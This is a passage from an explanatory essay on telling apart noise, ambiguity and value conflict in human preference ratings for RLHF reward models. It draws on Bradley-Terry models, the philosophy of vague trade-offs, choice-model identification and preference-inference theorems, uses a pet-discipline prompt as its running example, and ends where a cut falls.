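# Why noise, ambiguity and value conflict are hard to separate in human ratings

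## The three-way split of rater disagreement

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the systems' output. A rater may label a comment as toxic, score a reply from one to five, or pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. Raters often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined about 10,000 comparisons. In 39 per cent of them, some raters preferred one reply and some the other, even after the researchers set aside the pairs on which nobody felt strongly. A rater may also judge the same output differently on different days.

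Much of the literature on rating data sorts rater disagreement, under varying names, into noise, ambiguity and value conflict. Noise is variation that carries no information about what the rater thinks, caused, for example, by a slip of the mouse or a guess at the end of a long shift. Ambiguity is variation that occurs because raters can read the item, question or instructions in more than one way. Value conflict is the disagreement that remains when raters understand the item the same way and make no slips, because they care about different things.

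Each category has its own remedy. Developers usually average out noise by collecting more ratings per item, taking the majority, and giving less weight to raters with a poor record. To resolve ambiguity, they need to supply missing context or rewrite the instructions. Neither approach resolves a value conflict. For a value conflict, developers have to represent the disagreement as it stands and then decide whose view counts, whether that is the majority's, an affected group's or each user's own.

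### How ratings train a reward model

Sorting disagreements matters because ratings become a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method it is named after, RLHF, as a three-step process. Developers start with a language model that can already follow questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, typically a language model with a small extra layer that gives each reply to a prompt a single score. Finally, they train the original model to produce replies that score highly. Mishandling a disagreement in the second step therefore affects the chatbot's behaviour.

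The most common reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each reply a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is A's share of the combined strength. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives the form that developers use:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

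The probability that one reply is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding ten points to both does not change this probability. Training adjusts the scores to minimise $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, averaged over all recorded choices.

Consider what four votes on one pair do to the gap, leaving aside every other pair. A three-to-one vote fits best with a gap of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, which gives the favoured reply a 75 per cent chance. A two-to-two vote fits best with a gap of zero. A unanimous vote has no best gap at all, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If the developer first reduces the votes to a majority label, which is common practice, the three-to-one pair becomes indistinguishable from the unanimous one. (A real reward model scores thousands of pairs with the same parameters, so no pair fixes its own gap.)

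Lambert describes the observed preferences in this model as a "noisy reflection" of the underlying strengths. Each reply has a single strength that is the same for all raters, so the model can explain a dissenting vote in only one way: one reply is somewhat better, and the rater happened to choose the other. The formula assumes this explanation without requiring evidence for it.

### One split, told three times

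Zhang and colleagues print a prompt from their data that will serve as the running example: "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One reply goes on to list acceptable ways. The other rejects the premise and tells the user that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train or correct a pet. Suppose that four raters compare the replies and split two against two. (The split is invented for the purpose of illustration.)

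In the noise version of this example, all four raters prefer the rejection, but one clicked on the wrong side of the screen and another was tired, skimmed both replies and guessed. Averaging is the right response here. If raters record the choice they intend 80 per cent of the time and err independently, four of them will still split evenly in about 15 per cent of cases, but the majority of forty-one will almost never be wrong.

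The same split could come from ambiguity. In that case, all four raters think that hitting an animal is wrong and that a firm hand on the leash is fine. Two of them took "physically discipline" to mean hitting and chose the rejection. The other two took it to mean any correction by touch and chose the list. Adding raters would only measure more precisely how many people read the phrase each way. A line of context about what the user meant would make the four agree.

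The four raters might instead all understand the prompt to be about a light smack and make no mistakes in labeling. Two of them think that an adult who asks a practical question about their own animal should get an answer, while the other two put the animal's welfare first. This is value conflict. Clarifying the instructions, for example by adding "prefer the reply that discourages harm", would make the four labels agree without changing anyone's view. The developer would have settled the conflict for the raters, and the dataset would not show that they had disagreed.

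All three explanations produce the same four entries in the dataset, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is zero in each case. If the raters split because of noise, zero is wrong, because they all prefer the rejection. If they split because of ambiguity, zero averages the answers to two different questions, each of which has a clear answer. If they split because of value conflict, zero implies that the raters are indifferent, although all four have a preference.

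### What a wrong sorting costs

One mistake is to treat a minority's values as error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated this with 150 raters, split into an 80% majority and a 20% minority, who labelled 500 items with five labels per item. On some items, the two groups held different true opinions. As the share of those items rose, standard methods of combining labels remained accurate about the majority's opinion but became steadily less accurate about the minority's. One standard method's estimates of each rater's conscientiousness correlated at 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a method that took the groups into account. A manager who relied on the weaker estimates could dismiss careful raters for disagreeing with the majority.

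Real reward models show a related fault. In principle, a split vote should pull the gap between two replies' scores towards zero. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on real ratings and tested whether small gaps identified the pairs on which raters were seriously divided. On a measure where chance scores 0.5, the models scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every individual rating, so keeping all the votes was evidently not enough. A model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each reply reached 0.615, which is better than chance but well short of reliable detection.

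The opposite mistake is to treat careless labels as a real perspective. Ivey and colleagues point out that methods that learn from every label, without aggregating them, are likely to give too much weight to slips and deliberate junk. Filtering the raters beforehand is the obvious safeguard, but it can bring back the earlier problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) states in its subtitle that spam filtering distorts label distributions, and notes that genuine raters can behave like spammers, for instance by failing an attention check for an innocent reason.

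Clarification can also increase disagreement. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked people to rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Extra context reduced uncertainty on the most ambiguous items. When the researchers added context to every item regardless of need, disagreement between raters rose by about 2 per cent on word pairs and 3.5 per cent on comments. The increases were small, but the context cost money to gather. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a different kind of failure from research on television violence. A team at UCLA pursued agreement between coders so single-mindedly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* was put in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification hardly any viewer would have agreed with.

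### From one true label to label variation

For decades the standard models accounted for only one of the three categories, noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, trace the approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed a way to estimate each item's true label together with each rater's reliability. The procedure starts from provisional labels, estimates each rater's error rate against them, reweights the votes accordingly, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Applied to the pet prompt, it would use the raters' records on other items to break the tie, pick one reply as better, and lower its reliability estimates for the two raters who chose the other. Later versions added item difficulty and then accounted separately for raters who spam, but they still estimated one true label per item.

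A second line of work objected to that aim. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 for treating disagreement as a sign that an item has a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, brought the scattered objections together under the term "human label variation". The term covers cases in which the item is ambiguous, the rater is unsure, people genuinely disagree or several answers are correct, and it excludes errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She also sorts existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or by discarding contested items, and those that embrace it, by training on the individual labels. She separates errors from all other variation, which puts ambiguity and value conflict in the same category. She considers the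 question of how to tell errors from the rest important and largely overlooked.

Recent papers try to keep the information while removing the error. NUTMEG, the method that Ivey and colleagues tested in their simulation, assumes that each subpopulation of raters has one correct label for each item. A rater either gives the group's label or "spams", and the model estimates how often each rater does which. This preserves a minority's view when the minority matches a group on the researcher's list. But if two people from the same group disagree about smacking a dog, the model has to count at least one of them as spamming. The simulation made the same assumption about its raters, so the good results show that the method works when the assumption is true.

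*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) divides rater disagreement differently. Its method filters out "annotation errors", meaning logically inconsistent labels, and models "annotation disagreements". In the paper's example of a legitimate disagreement, two raters favour the same reply but disagree on whether the other reply is normal or bad. The pet split does not fit that description, because the preference itself reverses.

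The papers also disagree on how to classify an unclear instruction. Kraus and Kroll count it as noise, because better guidelines would remove it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) likewise counts a label as an error if it stems from a misunderstood instruction. Chen and Zhang reserve "ambiguity" for an individual's uncertainty about the item, and put underspecified instructions under disagreement, since each rater may be quite sure of a different answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "safety ambiguity" in its table of errors in preference data. Its example is a conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness, and its fix is more specific guidelines. Under the definitions used here, that example is a value conflict, and the fix is the decree from the third pet story.

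### Three senses of "separate"

Noise, ambiguity and value conflict could be separable in three senses: the categories could exclude one another, data could tell them apart, or people could define them without a theory of what people truly prefer. They can be separable in one sense but not another.

The categories are not mutually exclusive if a single rating can belong to two of them. For example, a rater who volunteers at an animal shelter might read "physically discipline" as "hit" because of her values. Clearer wording would change her rating, and different values might too, and there seems to be no fact about whether the ambiguity or her values are the real cause. When Zhang and colleagues classified disagreements by hand, they allowed for several causes per pair. A statistical model can also add up several influences on one rating, but the overlap is a problem for a developer who wants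 to attach one remedy to each item. Adding up the influences may also hide the overlap. In the model that Chew and colleagues propose for tasks without a shared truth, a single term represents stable differences in how a rater "interprets or evaluates" an item, so it combines differences in interpretation with differences in values.

Even categories that never overlap might produce identical data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it, under the stated assumptions. Suppose that raters toss a coin over the pet replies. Four of them will split two against two 37.5 per cent of the time. Four raters drawn at random from a large population divided equally into two firm camps will do so just as often. If each rater answers only once, adding more raters will not show which population they come from. Asking the same raters repeatedly would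 identify the coin-tossers, but it would not distinguish a rater who always reads the prompt in the same way from one with firm values. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the components of their model can become confounded when there are few raters or few repeats. They add that a stable pattern of agreement between two raters may come from a shared shortcut or the same training examples rather than a shared outlook.

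A decomposition of rater disagreement is theory-neutral if it needs no prior account of what a true preference or a correct reading is, and the published definitions of noise do not look neutral. Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that obscures "the true label". *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's "true internal judgment". Resnick and colleagues also observe that for some tasks an analyst could reasonably treat disagreement either as error or as part of the answer. When raters disagree about whether a post is "dehumanizing", one platform may hold that its policy determines the answer and that some raters missed it, while another may hold that a post which 60 per cent of raters find dehumanizing is somewhat dehumanizing.

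The definition of rater error can reverse a finding about ambiguity. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four raters judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other, and explained their answers. Two months later the same raters judged whether the explanations made sense. The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items when an error meant departing from the consensus label. They were about a third lower for ambiguous items when it meant that a rater later rejected their own explanation. Part of the ninefold difference is built in, because the researchers coded an item as ambiguous when raters had accepted more than one label for it. The reversal still matters, because the definition determines whether ambiguous items appear more or less prone to error.

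Appealing to a "true internal judgment" also assumes that the rater has one. A rater who faces the pet prompt may care about both the animal and the user's question without having a fixed way to weigh one against the other, or may form a preference only when asked to rate, based on whatever the wording of the rating question brings to mind.

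## Vague trade-off weights that look like noise

A rater may want both to protect the pet and to help the user, but have no answer for how many points of helpfulness make up for one point of safety. Her trade-off weight (how much one consideration counts against the other) is then vague, meaning that it has a range of values, none of which is wrong.

A rater who is unsure how to weigh two things she cares about doesn't clearly fit under noise, ambiguity or value conflict. She read the prompt as everyone else did and clicked the reply she meant to click, and she may not disagree with any other rater. But she has to pick a reply, and if she picks differently on different days, her ratings look like guesses.

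### Weights with limits but no exact value

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), the philosopher John Broome asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and thinks the question has no determinate answer. A building's impressiveness depends on its size, its importance in the landscape, the technical achievement behind it and more, and nothing settles exactly how to weigh these factors. Some comparisons are still easy. Broome ranks St Peter's above Stonehenge, and Stonehenge above a small gospel chapel. So vague weights still rule out some verdicts, such as ranking the chapel above Stonehenge.

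Broome finds the open ones by keeping one option fixed and varying the other. Suppose one career offers adventure and another offers security and a regular income. The secure career is better if the income is very high, and the adventurous one is better if it is very low. In between, there may be a range of incomes for which neither career is determinately better. We can do the same with the pet replies by keeping the reply that rejects physical discipline fixed and imagining ever more helpful versions of the list. A rater might turn down a useless list at once and accept a superb one, but find that neither verdict seems right for many versions in between.

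### The small-improvement argument

It is tempting to say that in the middle zone the two replies are equally good, so the rater is indifferent and might as well toss a coin. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule this out. With A for the list and B for the rejection, it runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, which is A with one unclear tip rewritten, is slightly better than A.
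3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B, and A+ would win.

In a well-known example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares law with philosophy and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary, with the same result.

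A version of the argument that concerns preferences rather than value is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a full statement in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. This version is more useful for rating data because it suggests a test. If a rater marks two replies as a tie, she may be indifferent or her trade-off weight may be vague. If one reply is then improved enough for her to notice, an indifferent rater should choose it, while a rater with a vague weight may still be unable to choose.

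### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

If the argument works, none of the three usual verdicts ("better", "worse" and "equally good") is simply true of the pair. Philosophers disagree about what to say instead.

Raz answers that the options are incomparable, meaning that all three verdicts are false and no other positive relation holds between the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person with reasons for each option is still justified in choosing either. On this view, a vote for either pet reply would have a reason behind it, unlike an accidental click.

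Chang thinks Raz reaches his conclusion too quickly. Suppose Mozart was neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one small step in a single respect could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If no step does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and a fourth relation must hold between them, which she calls being "on a par". Chang acknowledges that this reasoning resembles the puzzle in which losing one hair never makes someone bald, but she argues that the resemblance is superficial.

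Broome argues that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is, and that in the middle zone it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Philosophers often describe such vagueness through "sharpenings", the exact meanings a vague word could take without misuse. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. Each exact weight in the rater's range is a sharpening of "better", so A is definitely better only if it is better under every weight in that range.

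This makes a vague weight look a little like ambiguity, since "better" in the rating question can reasonably be read in several ways. But while a follow-up question could usually recover the one meaning a user had in mind for "physically discipline", it couldn't recover an exact weight from "better", because nobody had one in mind when writing the question.

Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, points out that the small-improvement argument alone fails to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparatives produce. Broome therefore relied on a further premise, the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. The principle implies that a zone of outright incomparability could not have blurred edges, though most people would expect it to. Broome concedes in *Incommensurateness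 Is Vagueness* (2022) that the principle has exceptions. In one, from Luke Elson, a traveller prefers large countries to all others but otherwise has no preference about size.

Broome now emphasises gradation more. As one option improves through the middle zone, the case for it seems to grow steadily, and vagueness explains this because the option is better on more and more sharpenings. This gradation also makes a vague weight hard to tell from noise. If a rater picks a sharpening at random each time, she chooses A as often as her sharpenings favour it. That frequency rises smoothly as A improves, much as a noisy rater's would.

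### A vague rater and a noisy one

An invented example shows how close the resemblance can be. Suppose that reply A, the list, scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, while reply B, the rejection, scores 5 and 7. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on safety. A's lead over B is

$$[8w + 3(1-w)] - [5w + 7(1-w)] = 7w - 4$$

so the replies tie at $w = 4/7$, about 0.571.

The first rater's weight is vague between 0.50 and 0.65. At the bottom of that range B leads by 0.5, and at the top A leads by 0.55, so neither is definitely better. Raising A's helpfulness to 8.2 would not make A definitely better, because B would still lead by 0.4 at the bottom of the range. When she has to choose, she draws a value uniformly at random from the range. She picks A if the value exceeds 0.571, which happens about 52% of the time.

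The second rater has an exact weight of 0.585, which gives A a lead of 0.095. His choices contain standard logistic noise, so the Bradley-Terry formula converts this lead directly into a probability of choosing A, which is also about 52%.

If A's helpfulness rises to 9, A's lead becomes $8w - 4$ and the tie moves down to $w = 0.50$. That is the bottom of the vague rater's range, so she always picks A. For the noisy rater, A's lead is 0.68, and he picks A only about 66% of the time. Repeating this one extra comparison often enough seems to distinguish the two raters.

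It does so only because the noise is logistic. Logistic noise is occasionally large enough to overturn even a big lead, but human error need not be logistic. A third rater might have an exact weight of 0.575 and flat noise, which shifts the lead by up to 0.525 in either direction, with all amounts equally likely. He picks A 52% of the time at first. Once A's helpfulness is 9, A's lead is 0.6, which is more than the noise can overturn, so he always picks A, just as the vague rater does.

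| A's helpfulness | Vague weight, 0.50 to 0.65 | Exact weight 0.585, logistic noise | Exact weight 0.575, flat noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 8.5 | 78% | 60% | 80% |
| 9 | 100% | 66% | 100% |

If an analyst can assume that noise is logistic, more comparisons can help distinguish a vague weight from a noisy exact one. This holds even if the analyst doesn't know the noise scale, the parameter that sets how random a person's choices are when one option leads the other by a given amount. A rater with an exact weight of 0.575 and a quarter of the standard noise scale matches the vague rater at 8 and 8.5, but chooses A only 92% of the time at 9. Under flat noise, the largest difference in the table is between 78% and 80%, and detecting it would take well over a thousand answers from one person.

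The contrast disappears if the error takes a slightly different form. Suppose a rater's exact weight is 0.575, but each time he applies it he misses by up to 0.075 in either direction, with all misses equally likely. The weight he uses then falls at random between 0.50 and 0.65, so his choice frequencies match the vague rater's on every possible pair. The two differ only in that a weight of 0.52 is a mistake for him but as good as any other in the range for her. Choice frequencies give no evidence about this difference, but experiments in which people knowingly vary their answers do.

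A rater with a vague weight can still be consistent. The range doesn't determine how she settles on a value, and if she always resolves doubt in favour of safety, she would pick B every time at the original scores. Her ratings would then look like those of someone with an exact weight and no noise.

### When the votes form a circle

Vague weights can also produce votes that contradict one another. Suppose that on Monday the vague rater compares B with A+, the improved list with a helpfulness score of 8.2. She settles on a weight of 0.55 and picks B. On Tuesday she compares A with B, settles on 0.60 and picks A. On Wednesday she compares A with A+ and picks A+. She has ranked A+ above A, A above B, and B above A+. A filter that removes inconsistent labels could delete some of these votes as errors, although each fits a weight within her range.

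The philosophers disagree about whether she has made a mistake. On the vagueness account, every sharpening ranks the three replies in a consistent order, so no single sharpening supports all of her votes. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), defends people whose choices form such a circle. Her example is someone who chooses interior design over banking and then switches to the same banking job without its annual bonus. That person ends up with less than she could have had, but Chang holds that the freedom to change direction, even when it leaves you worse off, is part of rational life. This defence is less convincing for a rater, who is usually paid to apply the same standard throughout.

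### Is the weight exact but unknown?

Someone might object that a vague weight is an exact weight that nobody has discovered. The rater's real weight might be 0.583, but she cannot find it by introspection, so she guesses, and her guesses vary. If so, the variation in her votes is error after all.

Chang answers with a case where ignorance is an implausible explanation. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. You also judge that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You don't seem to be missing any relevant information, and you are the authority on how things taste to you. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that your memory of the coffee may have faded by the time you taste the tea, as he had found with whiskies. Chang replies that you could instead compare two dresses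 hanging side by side.

Most ratings are not reports of taste, and Chang grants that a sceptic could accept her conclusion about coffee but reject it for other kinds of judgement. For judgements on which a person has no special authority, she describes a committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The careful comparison gives the members positive grounds for thinking so, beyond a lack of evidence that either is ahead. Anyone who insists that one philosopher has shown more talent has to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

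Chang adds in the later paper that she finds it hard to believe there is always an exact truth about whether one more dollar makes one career better than another, a truth that people are "too stupid to discover". In the example of the pet replies, if the rater's exact weight were 0.571, raising A's helpfulness from 8 to 8.01 would change the correct verdict from B to A. It is hard to say what in the rater's life or character would fix the weight that precisely.

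These replies make exact weights implausible but don't refute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the logic of comparatives leaves no gaps, so of any two things, one must be at least as good as the other. A rater who follows a company's guidelines may also be trying to match someone else's standard, and she may simply not know what it requires. So the coffee case supports vagueness best when the developer wants to know what the rater herself prefers.

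### What an average would be an average of

Averaging is defensible for slips because the average can approach the choice the rater intended. Averaging would also have a target if the rater had an exact trade-off weight but didn't know it, provided her guesses were centred on that weight.

When a rater's weight is vague, the average of her votes still converges as they accumulate, but the result depends on how she picks a value when forced to. The rater in the example picks evenly across her range, so her values average 0.575 and she chooses A slightly more often than B. Suppose a second rater has the same range but, perhaps out of caution, picks from its lower half three times out of four. Her values average about 0.556, and she chooses A only 29% of the time. From a long series of votes, we would conclude that the first rater prefers A and the second prefers B, although both consider the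 same weights acceptable.

A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the first rater's votes would score A about 0.095 higher than B. That lead is correct for the noisy rater whose weight is 0.585. For the first rater, it is one value in a range from a lead of 0.5 for B to a lead of 0.55 for A, and she has no more reason to endorse it than any other value in that range.

A developer who needs a single number can use 0.575, a weight that the rater would not reject. Choosing it is the developer's decision, much like deciding how few hairs count as bald. Chang doubts that a decision can settle this kind of comparison. She argues that calling a borderline man bald closes the question, but declaring one of two very different careers better leaves open how they really compare. If she is right that such options are on a par, a dataset that lists A as the better reply contains a false statement, however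 many votes went into it.

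## What statistical models can recover from choices

A developer can try to estimate how much weight a rater gives to conflicting values by fitting a statistical model to many of her choices, instead of choosing the weights for her. The model has to separate the variation due to her preferences from the variation due to noise. Several mathematical results show limits on how well this can be done from choices alone.

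### Preference strength divided by noise

The Bradley-Terry formula, as developers normally use it, treats every rater as equally random. To let raters differ, we can divide the gap between two scores by a noise scale $s$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/s}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{r_A - r_B}{s} = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is the log-odds of choosing A, which an analyst can estimate by watching the rater choose between the same two options many times. The left-hand side is the ratio of the gap to the noise scale. Doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, so the analyst can recover the ratio from the choices but not the gap or the noise scale separately.

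Suppose that Ana picks the list of ways to discipline a pet over the rejection 90% of the time, while Ben picks it 60% of the time. Ana's log-odds are $\ln 9$, or 2.20, and Ben's are $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, which is about 5.4 times smaller. Ben may care 5.4 times less than Ana about the difference between the replies and be equally noisy, or he may care equally and be 5.4 times noisier. He may also differ in both ways, for example by caring half as much and being 2.7 times noisier. The developer would like to know which is true, because if Ben is noisy, his preference is stronger than you would infer from the 60%, but if he only cares less, his preference is mild.

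Choices on other pairs do help an analyst estimate relative tastes. Suppose Ana and Ben are each equally noisy on every pair, and Ana picks her favourite in another pair 75% of the time (a log-odds of 1.10). If Ben differs from her only in noise, by that factor of 5.4, he should pick the same reply about 55% of the time. If he picks it 75% of the time, noise cannot be the only difference between them. With enough pairs, an analyst can work out how many points of helpfulness make up for a point of safety in Ben's choices, because his noise scale cancels out of that ratio.

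The earlier example of vague weights seemed to recover more, since it gave each rater both a weight and a noise scale. It did so by making the weights on helpfulness and safety add up to one, which assumes that all raters care the same amount overall.

### Scale and taste across many people

Few datasets contain enough repeated choices to estimate each rater separately, so analysts more often use a handful of choices from each of many people to estimate how tastes vary across the group. Economists who study travel and shopping have worked on this for decades, and some have claimed to separate differences in taste from differences in noise. Hess and Rose (2012) call these attempts misguided in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*

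In these models, $\beta$ lists how much a person cares about each attribute of an option, such as its time and cost, and $\alpha$ is the person's scale, which is large when noise is small. The choice formula contains only their product, $\theta = \alpha\beta$. If people differ in scale, all the entries of $\theta$ rise and fall together across people, so a noisy person will seem to care little about both time and cost. But people's tastes for time and cost might also rise and fall together without any difference in noise. A model that allows the entries of $\theta$ to be correlated covers both possibilities, so we cannot tell from it which one produced the correlation.

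Hess and Rose analysed 17,020 choices between two routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. They first assumed, as many analysts do, that tastes follow a normal distribution. Adding a separate random scale raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better, from −9,654 to −9,347. That is a large gain for one extra parameter, but it may come from a more flexible distribution of tastes. Multiplying a normal distribution by the log-normal one used for scale produces a new, more flexible shape, which may fit better whether or not people differ in how noisy their choices are. Earlier researchers would have taken the gain as evidence that people do differ in this way.

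They then removed this advantage by using log-normal distributions throughout. The product of two log-normals is also log-normal, so a separate scale no longer gives the distribution a new shape. One model allowed scale to vary and kept the tastes for time and cost independent of each other. Its estimated differences in scale were large and highly significant, and its log-likelihood was −9,326.5. A model with correlated tastes and no separate scale reached −9,326.7. The two models have the same number of parameters and fit almost equally well, but an analyst who used only the first would conclude that people differ greatly in how noisy their choices are.

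Attributing all differences between people to scale can also distort estimates of taste. When Hess and Rose let people differ only in scale, they estimated the value of an hour's travel time at 8.65 Danish kroner, compared with 37.91 kroner in a model with no differences between people.

Hess and Train (2017) note in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that scale is only one of many sources of correlation between tastes. In their example, some appliance buyers respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, which makes the two tastes positively correlated. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation, while differences in scale raise it. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, the analyst cannot tell from the choices how much each source contributed. The same problem arises in models that sort people into a few classes with different tastes, even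 if the analyst adds a separate scale within each class.

Hess and Train also explain that a person has a large noise scale if factors outside the model strongly affect their choices. The scale therefore measures more than noise as defined here. If a reward model has information about helpfulness and safety but not tone, a rater who cares a lot about tone will look noisy. A developer who gives her votes less weight for that reason would be discounting a value that the model omits.

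An analyst can test whether the correlations have the pattern that differences in scale alone would produce. Hess and Train warn that a match is weak evidence, because other causes might produce a similar pattern and a small dataset may not reveal the difference. Hess and Rose suggest explaining scale with measured facts about the person or the choice, such as how many items a rater had already judged that day, or adding other kinds of data. A measured fact helps separate noise from tastes only if it affects noise but not tastes. Fatigue may affect both, since a tired rater may make more mistakes and also stop caring about small differences in safety.

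### Where noise runs out as an explanation

Suppose that Cleo picks the list only 10% of the time. Her log-odds are −2.20, while Ana's are +2.20. A noise scale is positive by definition, so dividing a preference gap by it can't change the gap's sign. More noise can pull Ana's 90% down towards 50%, but not below it. If many repeated choices confirm both percentages, a difference in noise scale alone can't explain why Ana and Cleo choose differently.

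Choice data can therefore rule out one explanation of a disagreement, but this depends on having repeated votes from each rater. Two raters who each pick the list 60% of the time will disagree 48% of the time when each votes once, so one vote from Ana and one from Cleo would show very little.

Several other explanations also remain possible. Cleo may put animal welfare first, or she may have read "physically discipline" as hitting. She may also have misunderstood the screen and be clicking on the reply she likes less. Such a misunderstanding produces systematic and frequent errors, which no value of the noise scale can represent.

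### Preferences and rationality cannot both come from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result that covers mistakes of any kind. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and errors. Together they produce the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person does in every situation:

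$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$.

Suppose Cleo always picks the rejection over the list. She might want the rejection and choose what she wants, want the list but always choose what she wants less, or have no preference and pick rejections out of habit. All three explanations fit her choices perfectly. Collecting more choices would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows everything about how she behaves.

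Armstrong and Mindermann show in two steps that choosing the simplest account is not a reliable way to tell the true planner and reward function from the strange alternatives. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Any planner and reward function that fit Cleo's behaviour fully describe it, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So no account that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The habit account adds only a few symbols to that description, to specify that she wants nothing, so its length is within a small constant of the minimum. An account on which she wants exactly whatever she does, and always does what she wants, is about as short.

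The second step starts from the true account and reverses it. For any planner $p$, define a planner $-p$ that flips the sign of the reward function before doing anything else, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person with the opposite of Cleo's wants and a flipped planner would behave exactly as Cleo does, and would take only a few more symbols to describe. So a preference for simple explanations barely distinguishes what Cleo wants from the opposite.

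Both steps assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. Someone could design a language that abbreviates the true account to a single character, but only if they already knew the true account. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the strange ones. The near-tie between a reward function and its opposite doesn't depend on this conjecture.

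Nobody would seriously propose that Cleo always picks what she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational that they could not have learned from observation alone. Requiring a noise scale to be positive is a small assumption of this kind, because it means that people tend to choose what they prefer. The assumption is usually safe for ratings, but it fails on every item for a rater who thinks that 1 is the top score on a five-point scale.

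### What a pooled reward model learns

Most reward models have even less information, because the identity of the person who cast each vote isn't included in their input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the model. It includes a rater's identity, the objective the rater had in mind and momentary errors of judgement. Their mathematics therefore represents noise, ambiguity and value conflict as a single unobserved variable. They then examine how a Bradley-Terry reward model handles variation when its input doesn't include the source.

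Their answer is that the model ranks replies by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. In this setting, a reply's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other replies. The proof comes from the condition for the best fit. Write $\hat r_a$ for the score that the model gives reply $a$, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. Leaving aside the small penalty that developers may add to keep scores from growing too large, the best-fitting scores satisfy

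$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c) \quad \text{for every reply } a$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for reply $a$, and the right side is its actual number of wins. A reply with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so replies with more actual wins also have higher scores. This still holds with the penalty.

Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a three-option example to show how this can mislead. The version below uses their numbers for three replies to the pet prompt, the third of which is evasive.

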